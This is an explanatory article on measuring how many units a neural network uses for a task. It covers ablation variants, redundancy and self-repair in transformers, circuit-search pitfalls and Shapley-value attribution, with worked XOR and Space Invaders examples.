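# How many units a neural network uses for a task: distributed computation, redundancy and small sufficient subsets

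## Units, ablation and what it means for a network to use a unit

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many small, similar calculations. Each calculation is a unit, or neuron. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. One such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes ReLU as the simplest of these functions and perhaps the most common.

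A training algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights until the outputs come close to the right answers on a large set of examples. It does not assign jobs to particular neurons, so finding out which neurons matter for a task takes experiments. A trained network may spread the task over most of its neurons, or a small group may be enough to perform it. Both can be true of the same network if neurons duplicate one another's work.

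Neurons are arranged in layers. In a plain feedforward network, usually called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every neuron receives the activations of the whole previous layer. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. The readout is the final set of weights, which turns the last hidden layer's activations into an answer.

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, combines MLP layers with attention. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token's position the transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLP layers work on each position separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results back into it. The "unit" in an experiment may therefore be a single MLP neuron or a whole attention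 head, and knowing how many heads a network uses for a task tells us little about how many neurons it uses. In image networks the unit is often a filter, a small pattern detector that the network applies all over the image. In some large language models it is an expert, a block of neurons that runs only on some tokens.

### Two expectations

The classic statement of the idea that knowledge spreads over most units comes from work on parallel distributed processing (PDP), a 1980s research programme that modelled thought as the joint activity of many simple units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts local representations, in which each entity has its own unit, with distributed representations, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. In the paper's example, a network learns that chimpanzees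 like onions. Learning changes the connections from every unit active in the chimpanzee pattern, and because the gorilla pattern shares many of those units, the network's estimate that gorillas like onions rises too. Each connection helps to store many items, so no item is stored in a single identifiable place.

This gave engineers hope that a network that stores things in patterns should survive the loss of a few parts. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) collected earlier results of this kind, including a Hopfield network (a type of memory network) that suffered no serious harm from losses of up to 40%. Researchers disagreed about the reason. Some credited spare capacity, meaning that the network is larger than the problem requires. Von Seelen and Mallot objected that a network uses all its resources to balance accuracy against computing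 time, so tolerance of damage does not prove that any units were idle. Kulakov and colleagues also cite networks that did not tolerate the loss of any units.

PDP allowed for some localization. Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for very different kinds of thing, with distributed patterns inside each module, and called their representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Some PDP models assigned a unit to each remembered event, according to the encyclopedia article *Parallel Distributed Processing Models of Memory*.

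The rival expectation is that a few units carry out each function. This is appealing because the wiring of such a network would mirror what the network has learned. Much current research looks for circuits, subsets of a network's units and connections that carry out one behaviour. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) note in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers in this field conventionally consider smaller circuits easier to interpret. This convention gives researchers a reason to search for small circuits, which is worth remembering when they find them.

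### Why the count depends on the unit

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a colour or a curve at a certain angle. Sometimes one neuron corresponds to one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by a team at the AI company Anthropic, treated features more generally as directions in activation space, meaning particular combinations of activations across several neurons. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly.

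*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with two neurons that represent three colours. Their activations are (1, 0) for red, (−0.5, 0.87) for green and (−0.5, −0.87) for blue, which are directions 120 degrees apart. The activations can be negative because these neurons have no ReLU. Each colour's reading is calculated by multiplying the current activations by that colour's pair of numbers, adding the two products and applying a ReLU. When the input is green, the green reading is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, while red and blue both come to −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. When red and green are both present, each of their readings is only 0.5, so superposition suits features that are rarely active at the same time.

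In this example, green uses two neurons, and blue uses the same two. Fixing the first neuron at zero eliminates the red reading and lowers the green and blue readings to 0.75. If we count directions instead of neurons, each colour uses one direction.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues extend this point beyond single layers. A fact such as "the sky is blue" might involve neurons in several layers and still correspond to one direction in the space of all the network's weights. Their method recovered known mechanisms of this sort from three toy models, though they say that scaling it up remains a challenge. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that there is also no good estimate of how many features large models contain. A behaviour that depends on one direction may need hundreds of neurons, so evidence that a behaviour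 uses few directions does not show that it uses few neurons.

### Switching units off

The basic experiment is ablation, which means fixing a unit's activation at a constant and running the network again to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the constant to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the unit's average activation over a dataset.

The choice between mean and zero ablation matters because a unit can contribute through both its average activation and its variation around that average. Suppose a neuron's activation stays around 5, varying slightly between inputs. The variation carries information, but later layers have also adjusted during training to the average of 5. Mean ablation removes only the variation, while zero ablation removes the average as well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a unit.

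In a transformer, the side effects of ablating one component can reach later ones, because every component reads from the same residual stream. Zeroing a head that is irrelevant to the task may give later components that do matter inputs outside the range they received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this explanation for its finding that preserving performance required keeping more heads and MLP layers under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

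Resample ablation replaces a unit's activation with its activation on a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes searching for the constant replacement that does the least damage, starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent (the step-by-step method also used to train networks). Any damage that remains with the best constant is hard to attribute to a badly chosen replacement, so this is a stricter test of whether the unit's information matters.

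### Five questions that sound like one

"Does the network use this unit?" can mean at least five things.

A unit is active if its activation is above zero on the inputs in question. This is easy to check but is weak evidence that the network uses the unit, because the later weights may give the activation no influence on the answer.

A unit carries information if knowing its activation would help someone predict the answer or some property of the input. The network itself may not use that information.

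A unit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour breaks down when that unit is ablated and everything else is left running. A set of units is necessary if ablating them all together destroys the behaviour, even if ablating any one of them alone does not.

One way to define whether a network uses a unit is to ask whether the unit belongs to a sufficient set, which is a set that preserves the behaviour when the experimenter ablates all the other units under test. The units under test may be only part of the network. For example, an experiment on MLP neurons commonly leaves every attention head running. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. Performance usually declines gradually, so these definitions need a threshold for what counts as preserved. Some researchers prefer graded credit, such as Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over all orders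 of adding the units.

Ablating units in a large network cannot show whether a smaller network could have learned the task. The direct test is to train smaller networks. There is no general reason for training to use as few units as possible when more are available, and a smaller network may be able to represent a solution that training never finds.

Two arrangements account for most of the disagreement about how many units a network uses. In a redundant network, units can replace one another, so the network can lose some of them without harm. Division of labour means that each unit supplies a different part of the computation, so losing any unit does harm. Every unit may be active and informative in both cases, so researchers need ablation to distinguish them.

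### A worked example

XOR is a function of two bits, x1 and x2, that is true when exactly one of them is 1. Jurafsky and Martin give a network that computes it with two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2, where a value above 0.5 reads as true

On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), h1 takes the values 0, 1, 1, 2 and h2 takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1. The outputs are 0, 1, 1, 0, all correct. Setting h1 to zero changes the outputs to 0, 0, 0, −2, so the network never outputs true. Setting h2 to zero instead changes them to 0, 1, 1, 2, which is OR and is wrong on (1,1).

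The minimum number of hidden ReLU neurons needed to compute XOR is two, because one cannot do it. Let z be the single neuron's weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The ReLU never decreases as z grows, so a readout with a threshold amounts to a single cutoff on z, with "true" on one side and "false" on the other. XOR would need z(0,1) and z(1,0) on the true side and z(0,0) and z(1,1) on the false side. This is impossible because z(0,1) + z(1,0) always equals z(0,0) + z(1,1), and two numbers on one side of a cutoff cannot have the same total as two numbers on the other.

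We can now replace each neuron with five identical copies and divide the output weights by five. Every copy of h1 then has the output weight 0.2, every copy of h2 has −0.4, and the ten-neuron network gives exactly the same outputs as the original. Replicating hidden units also has a practical use, and Kulakov and colleagues list it among the published procedures for making networks tolerate faults.

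Suppose that we keep a copies of h1 and b copies of h2 and set the rest to zero. The output is 0 on (0,0), 0.2a when exactly one bit is 1, and 0.4(a − b) on (1,1). Correct answers on all four inputs require 0.2a > 0.5, so a must be at least 3. They also require 0.4(a − b) ≤ 0.5, so b must be at least a − 1. The smallest solution is three copies of h1 and two of h2.

| Copies left on (h1, h2) | Other copies | Output on (0,0) | Output on (0,1) and (1,0) | Output on (1,1) | Correct answers |
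|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | none ablated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| 4, 5 | zero | 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 4 of 4 |
| 5, 4 | zero | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 of 4 |
| 5, 3 | zero | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 of 4 |
| 3, 2 | zero | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 of 4 |
| 2, 2 | zero | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| 3, 1 | zero | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3 of 4 |
| 4, 2 | zero | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 of 4 |
| 1, 1 | zero | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| 1, 1 | mean | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 of 4 |
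| 1, 1 | zero, readout refitted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 4 |

No single ablation changes an answer, so no neuron is necessary. Yet any two copies of h2 form a necessary set, as do any three copies of h1. The copies of each neuron are redundant, but the two kinds divide the labour, because no number of h1 copies can replace h2. Three copies of h1 can be chosen in ten ways and two copies of h2 in ten ways, which makes a hundred different minimal sufficient sets, and none of the ten neurons belongs to all of them. It would be wrong to call any one of these sets "the five neurons that compute XOR", because the other 99 are also sufficient.

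Mean ablation gives a different number. Over the four inputs, h1 averages 1 and h2 averages 0.25. If one copy of each stays on, the eight ablated copies add a constant 4 × 0.2 × 1 − 4 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4 to the output. The remaining pair adds 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which brings the totals to 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. These are all on the correct side of the 0.5 cutoff, so two neurons are sufficient. This result depends on the constant, which raises the output to just under the cutoff before the pair adds anything.

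Refitting the readout also reduces the number of neurons needed to two. An experimenter can keep one copy of each neuron, set the rest to zero, and recover the original network by resetting the output weights to 1 and −2. This shows that a simple readout can extract the answer from the two neurons, but not that the ten-neuron network could run on them with its own weights.

The remaining questions have different numbers as answers. None of the ten neurons is active on (0,0), five are active on (0,1) or (1,0), and all ten are active on (1,1). One copy of h1 contains enough information to determine every answer, since its value is 1 exactly when XOR is true. A simple threshold on that value cannot compute XOR, but a more flexible decoder could.

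### What "minimal" can mean in a published count

In the table, three copies of h1 and two of h2 are sufficient, but adding a fourth copy of h1 makes the network fail on (1,1). Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding units to a set that passes can never make it fail, so zero ablation on this network is not monotonic. As a result, the standard search, which starts from the full network and tries to remove one unit at a time, can miss removable units in a single pass. A pass that tries the h1 copies first ends with five neurons, but one that starts with the h2 copies ends with seven, because it can remove only one copy of h2 while all five copies of h1 are on. A second pass would remove the two extra copies of h2.

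A search that removes units one at a time until it can remove no more may still miss a smaller sufficient set. Hadad and colleagues show this with a toy circuit whose six components compute x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2 and a constant 0. The circuit outputs the XOR of all six, which equals x2. The output is still correct with only x2 and the two copies of x1. Removing any one of these three makes it wrong, but removing both copies of x1 leaves x2, which is sufficient alone. The pair x1 and (x1 XOR x2) also gives the correct output, and no part of that pair does. So this circuit has an irreducible set of two components and another of one. A weaker standard, which Hadad and colleagues take from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), requires only that the set contain at least one component whose removal makes the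 output wrong. Searches can meet this standard very quickly, but the circuits they find are larger. The size of a "minimal" circuit is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient set, unless there is a proof that no smaller set is sufficient.

The number of units found also depends on the inputs used to test sufficiency. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with single neurons as the units. When they checked sufficiency only on sampled inputs, the circuits averaged 12.6 neurons, but only 19% of them still matched the full network throughout a small neighbourhood around those inputs. Circuits certified for the whole neighbourhood averaged 15.8 neurons. The replacement value made little difference in this network. In a separate comparison, the circuits averaged 20.0 neurons under zero ablation and 19.2 under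 mean ablation. This gap is much smaller than the one between five and two in the XOR example, and there is no general rule for how large it will be.

We therefore can't say how many units a network uses without specifying a test. The test must define the kind of unit, the inputs, the value that replaces an ablated activation, whether the readout stays fixed after training, and how much performance must remain after ablation.

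## Why removing one unit at a time can miss redundant units

The simplest ablation experiment switches off one unit, measures the output, switches the unit back on and moves to the next. A large change suggests that the network was relying on the unit. If the output doesn't change, however, the network may still be using the unit. In the ten-neuron XOR network, for example, ablating any single neuron changes none of the answers, even though those ten neurons compute all of them.

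### Where the inference fails

The inference is valid only if removing a unit that contributes to an output always changes that output. This is false under overdetermination, where two units supply the same thing and either is enough. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a toy example, which they call an OR gate, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Two attention heads, A1 and A2, each add 1 to a sum x, and a receiving unit computes B = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). With both heads on, x is 2, the ReLU turns 1 − x = −1 into 0, and B is 1. With one head on, x is 1 and B is still 1. B falls to 0 only when both heads are off.

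The inference also assumes that ablating one unit doesn't change the activity of the others. This assumption fails for a backup unit, which becomes active only when the main unit fails. Suppose that an earlier part of the network computes a value u, a main unit m copies it, a backup unit computes b = ReLU(u − m), and the output is m + b. When u is 1, the intact network has m = 1 and b = 0. Ablating m raises b to 1, so the output stays at 1. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) use a similar equation to model self-repair, the tendency of later components to compensate for an ablated one.

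Philosophers of causation call the backup case preemption. Chen and colleagues say preemption can prevent researchers from recovering key mechanisms, citing Mueller's 2024 workshop paper *Missed causes and ambiguous effects*. Mueller also warns of non-transitivity, where A affects B and B affects C but changing A leaves C unchanged. The backup example has this property, since m controls b and b feeds the output.

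A unit can also affect the output yet have a net effect of zero, because another unit cancels its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an early component adds x to the output and a later component responds by adding −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Zeroing the early component also removes the response, so the output changes by only 0.3x. If the response were −x, the output would not change.

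The table gives the output in each case, with u and x set to 1. Its last row adds two opposed units that are not connected to each other.

| Arrangement (first unit, second unit) | Both on | First off | Second off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate (A1, A2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Main unit and backup (m, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial cancellation (1, then −0.7 in response) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
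| Full cancellation (1, then −1 in response) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unconnected opposites (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The OR gate and the backup have identical rows, so ablation cannot distinguish them. Their activations in the intact network differ, because both heads of the OR gate are active while b is silent. The intact network therefore uses two units in the OR gate and one in the backup case, although b would be sufficient if m were missing. Counting a unit as "used" because it belongs to a sufficient set is too broad unless the unit must also be active in the intact network.

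### Backup heads and self-repair in transformers

The best-known example in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities. The paper measured performance by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, and it averaged 3.56 in the intact model.

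Wang and colleagues identified three heads, the name movers, that copy the right name to the output. They then ablated all three together, replacing their activations with averages over sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had compensated, and Wang and colleagues labelled the eight with the largest direct influence "backup name movers".

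Before the ablation, four of these eight heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the wrong name. The label "backup name mover" therefore covers some overdetermination as well as preemption. Rushing and Nanda later observed that backup name movers also move names in ordinary text, without any ablation.

Two "negative name movers" in the same model work against the name movers by lowering the score of whichever name they attend to, perhaps to limit the penalty for confident mistakes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a head of this kind in the larger GPT-2 medium. Such heads can also be detected from their weights, without ablation. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used this approach to classify all three name movers as name-copying heads and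 both negative name movers as name-suppressing heads.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. So self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

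Their experiment used 1,209 factual prompts and ablated whole layers instead of single heads. For each layer, they compared its direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top-ranked token, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when later layers can change in response to the ablation. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, later changes offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

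Some of this restoration came from later attention layers that increased their own contributions, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. The rest came from MLP layers that normally push the preferred token's logit down and did so less after the ablation. The proportions varied with depth, and when the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLP layers. That response is the partial cancellation from the table on a larger scale, so the MLP layers were not acting as a spare copy of the attention layer.

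Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several model families, using general text instead of a narrow task. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

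LayerNorm can offset part of the effect of removing a head even when no other unit takes over. Before a transformer calculates its logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by less and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose that the correct token's logit is 10, that the head contributes 0.5 of it, and that the divisor shrinks enough to scale everything up by 2%. Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a change of 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so rescaling offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 loss. They estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but they treat this as a rough guide because the ratios are so noisy.

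They also looked for the neurons responsible for the rest of the repair. On any one token, a few neurons in the last MLP layer often did much of the repair, mostly by cancelling less than before. These neurons changed with the text, so there is no fixed list of backup neurons to add to a count. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

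Components also oppose each other when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between the two contributions was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones.

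Patrawala and colleagues then rescaled one layer's contribution before it reached the next layer. The next layer's output opposed the contribution more strongly when they doubled it, and often pointed in the missing direction when they removed it, especially in early layers. This resembles self-repair, but they warn that such extreme changes put a model in states it never reaches in normal use, and that the compensation may have a separate cause. They found no systematic correction between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, so this mechanism is unlikely to explain the backup name movers.

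Single ablations are still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit searches only need to sort components into important and unimportant, and that a few components matter far more than the rest. Those components still stand out even if later layers compensate for part of their removal. Single ablations are most likely to miss borderline components, and components in narrow tasks like name moving, where the repair is nearly complete.

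### What redundancy does to gradient scores

Ablating every connection in a large model is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly. Edge attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change in activation that an ablation would cause. It can score all the connections between components in one backward pass.

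When both heads in the OR gate are on, x is 2. B = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) stays at 1 for any x above 1, so its slope at x = 2 is 0. Ablating either head would change that head's activation by −1, so each head's score is −1 × 0 = 0. The method finds neither head, even though B depends entirely on the pair.

Real networks often have smooth curves instead of flat ones, but the result is similar. If B is instead an S-shaped logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))), its slope with both heads on is about 0.000003. Ablating one head lowers B by 0.007, and ablating both lowers it by 0.99. The gradient underestimates the effect of ablating one head, but even a perfect estimate would be tiny. The larger problem is that the gradient and single-head ablation both leave the other copy running.

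One remedy is denoising, which runs the model on corrupted activations and restores one at a time. The usual procedure, noising, runs the model normally and corrupts one activation at a time. When both heads of the original OR gate are off, x is 0 and the slope is 1, so each head scores 1 and denoising finds both. But denoising fails on an AND gate, such as B = ReLU(x − 1), where both heads are necessary. When both are off, this curve is flat, so each head scores 0. Noising finds both heads of the AND gate, because removing either one stops the gate from working.

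Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a path from all activations at zero to their normal values. For the OR gate, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each head gets 0.5 and the scores add up to the gate's full output. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to neurons in VGG-16, an image classifier, using 50 runs per image, compared with one for the plain gradient score. A neuron with zero activation always gets zero credit, so the silent backup b would get none.

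### What redundancy does to circuit searches

A greedy search does slightly better than plain gradients on an OR gate because it finds one of the two heads. The widely used ACDC algorithm starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, testing one connection at a time. It permanently deletes a connection if removing it barely increases the KL divergence, which measures how far the new output probabilities are from the original ones.

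Suppose ACDC tests A1 first. B stays at 1 without A1's connection, so ACDC deletes it. Removing A2's connection would then lower B from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps that one. The resulting circuit contains only A2, whereas testing A2 first would have left only A1. Methods that train a mask over all the connections at once have the same weakness, because they reward small circuits and a second copy adds a connection without improving the output. The mask's starting values then determine which copy is kept.

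Chen and colleagues looked for these gates in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They labelled a connection OR if only denoising found it, AND if only noising found it, and ADDER (meaning that contributions add up) if both did. Removing one OR connection into a component had little effect, whereas removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. OR connections into a component mostly came from heads with the same function, which fits redundancy, while AND connections mostly came from heads with different functions, which fits division of labour.

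We can't use these labels to measure how much of GPT-2 is redundant. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of the three types, while the gradient and mask methods found far fewer OR connections. The noising and denoising circuits also need to be similar in size, because the procedure mislabels ADDER connections when one is much larger.

Redundancy also makes circuits vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits per method with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair differed. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect-object task, combining noising with denoising reduced the average difference by about 22 connections for ACDC and 90 for EdgePruning, a mask method.

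A search that tests every possible circuit can still find more than one that works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to enumerate every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. They found many different circuits inside it that also computed XOR without error. The XOR example in the previous section had a hundred minimal sufficient sets because it contained deliberate copies, but this network had none. The circuits may overlap, so their number does not measure redundancy. But because many circuits work, one circuit's perfect performance cannot show that the network relies only on that circuit.

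A sufficient circuit can consist largely of units that were inactive in the intact network. Khakzar and colleagues demonstrated this in VGG-16 with a search deliberately designed to favour inactive neurons. It repeatedly removed the least important active neuron but never an inactive one. Removing a neuron changes the inputs to the next layer, which can activate neurons that were previously at zero. When the search had cut the network to a tenth of its neurons, about 69% of those remaining had been inactive in the intact network. This result shows only that such circuits are possible, but a published method without this bias also selected originally inactive neurons. They made up about 8% of its selection even with the most favourable starting values.

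### Better tests and what they cost

Researchers can instead ablate units together, but the number of possible sets grows rapidly with set size. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Even testing every set of three would not have exposed the name movers' role, because ablating all three reduced performance by only 5%. Researchers therefore need a hypothesis about which units belong together. Joint ablation can also hide units with opposing effects, as the last row of the table shows. And since removing enough units will break any network, a large drop is weak evidence that the chosen units matter unless ablating random sets of the same size does less damage.

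Wang and colleagues proposed a completeness test for circuits. For every subset K of the circuit, the circuit with K ablated should perform about as well as the whole model with K ablated. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel but needs only one, and a researcher has found only the first. If K is that entire circuit, nothing remains of the researcher's circuit after the ablation, but the model still performs the task using the other copy, so the difference in performance shows that the researcher's circuit is incomplete.

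Their own circuit had 26 heads, which gives about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads revealed only small gaps, but a greedy search for the worst subset found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit was therefore incomplete, and the heads in these subsets mostly didn't form a recognizable group that would explain what was missing.

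Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Running alone, it came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. The simpler circuit therefore looks better if each circuit is tested only on its own, even though it leaves out the redundancy. Removing random subsets and whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

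A completeness test that needs less compute removes the whole circuit from the model once and checks whether the behaviour disappears. To pass, the circuit must contain every branch of an OR gate but only one branch of an AND gate, because losing one branch is enough to break an AND gate. Running the circuit alone has the opposite requirements. A circuit should therefore pass both tests before anyone treats it as a full list of the units involved.

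Chen and colleagues recommend combining noising and denoising in the search itself. This requires both kinds of run but avoids testing every combination. Removing the circuits found this way did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that they included more of the redundant branches. But the two kinds of circuit performed about the same when run alone, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate. Researchers can also look for alternative circuits by repeating an ordinary search with different orders or random seeds, but each repeat requires a full search, and they can never be sure that they have found them all.

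Attribution methods can also evaluate a unit in many contexts instead of only in the intact network. Shapley values average a unit's contribution over these contexts, so each head of the OR gate receives half the credit. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, argue that this average is unsuitable for deciding what to discard, because a redundant input can still get a positive score. They replace the average with the minimum, so an input scores zero if it adds nothing in at least one context.

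The method requires that an input which adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. An AND gate breaks this condition, because A1 adds nothing alone but adds 1 once A2 is present. A1's minimum contribution is therefore zero, even though the gate cannot work without it. In the OR gate, both heads have a minimum contribution of zero because each is redundant while the other is present, but discarding both would destroy the output.

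## Shapley values and the index of distributed computation

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In a neural network, the members are units and the earnings are the network's performance. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues used this idea in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004) to find which parts of a network support a function. Their method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), ablates many combinations of units and calculates each unit's contribution from the results.

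### How the credit is divided

Let v(S) be the network's performance when the units in a set S are on and all the others are ablated. Suppose that we start with every unit ablated and switch the units on one at a time, in some order. A unit's marginal contribution is the change in performance when its turn comes. Its Shapley value, φ, is the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orderings. For unit i in a network of n units:

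φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orderings, and S is the set of units that come before i in each one.

The two-neuron XOR network is a simple example if performance is the number of correct answers out of four. With both neurons off, the network always outputs false, which is correct on two inputs. It gets three right with only h1 on, two with only h2 on, and four with both. If h1 comes first, it adds one correct answer and h2 then adds another. If h2 comes first, it adds nothing and h1 then adds two. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 1.5 for h1 and 0.5 for h2.

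The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the credit that satisfies four conditions:

- The contributions add up to the difference in performance between the full network and the fully ablated one.
- Two units get equal credit if they have the same effect on every set of other units.
- A unit gets no credit if it never changes performance.
- If performance is the sum of two scores, a unit's credit is the sum of its credits for each score.

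These conditions make the division fair, but none of them requires redundant units to get less credit than units that cannot be replaced.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires measuring the network's performance with all 2^n subsets of its n units, so researchers usually sample random orderings and average the results. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied this method to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, by using two shortcuts. They stopped evaluating an ordering once the network was missing so many filters that it barely worked, and they concentrated their samples on filters whose place in the top 100 was uncertain. Each shortcut reduced the computation about tenfold.

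Ablating the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Ablating 20 random filters did not change accuracy. The top 20 are therefore close to a necessary set, but the experiment does not show that they could classify images without the other 17,196.

Some filters have negative Shapley values, meaning that they lower performance on average. Ghorbani and Zou looked for such filters in a network that classified faces by gender and was much less accurate for Black women. Ablating the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for that group from 54.7% to 81.9%, without retraining.

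### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared MSA with single ablations in a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections, small enough to examine in detail. An evolutionary algorithm had produced the network's wiring and weights to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Twelve neurons received a compressed version of two game frames, and six represented possible actions. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for human players, so it had learned the game only moderately well.

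Ablating input neuron −1 or input neuron −9 did serious damage, while ablating neuron 0 had almost no effect. But when Fakhar and Hilgetag cut single connections, cutting the one from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. This was puzzling because ablating neuron 0 removes that connection along with its ten others.

With 1,000 sampled orderings, MSA ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons and its self-connection first among the connections. It also gave a large negative value to the connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0, which had seemed unimportant when cut alone.

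Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Neuron −4 excites it, while its connection to itself inhibits it, so the network can choose other actions. Without this self-connection, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player stops moving and shooting. Cutting the input from neuron −4 as well removes the excitation and restores normal play, while cutting that input alone does no harm.

The two units are antagonistic, because removing the second repairs the damage done by removing the first. If they were redundant, the first removal would be harmless and the second would do the damage. Neuroscientists call this kind of repair the Sprague effect, after experiments in which a second brain lesion partly or completely reversed the effects of an earlier one.

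A simplified version with only these two connections reproduces the signs of their Shapley values. In this version, performance is 0 when the excitatory input is on without the self-connection, and 1 otherwise. Adding the self-connection changes nothing if the input is off but raises performance by 1 if the input is on, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Adding the input lowers performance by 1 if the self-connection is off and changes nothing if it is on, so the input's Shapley value is −0.5.

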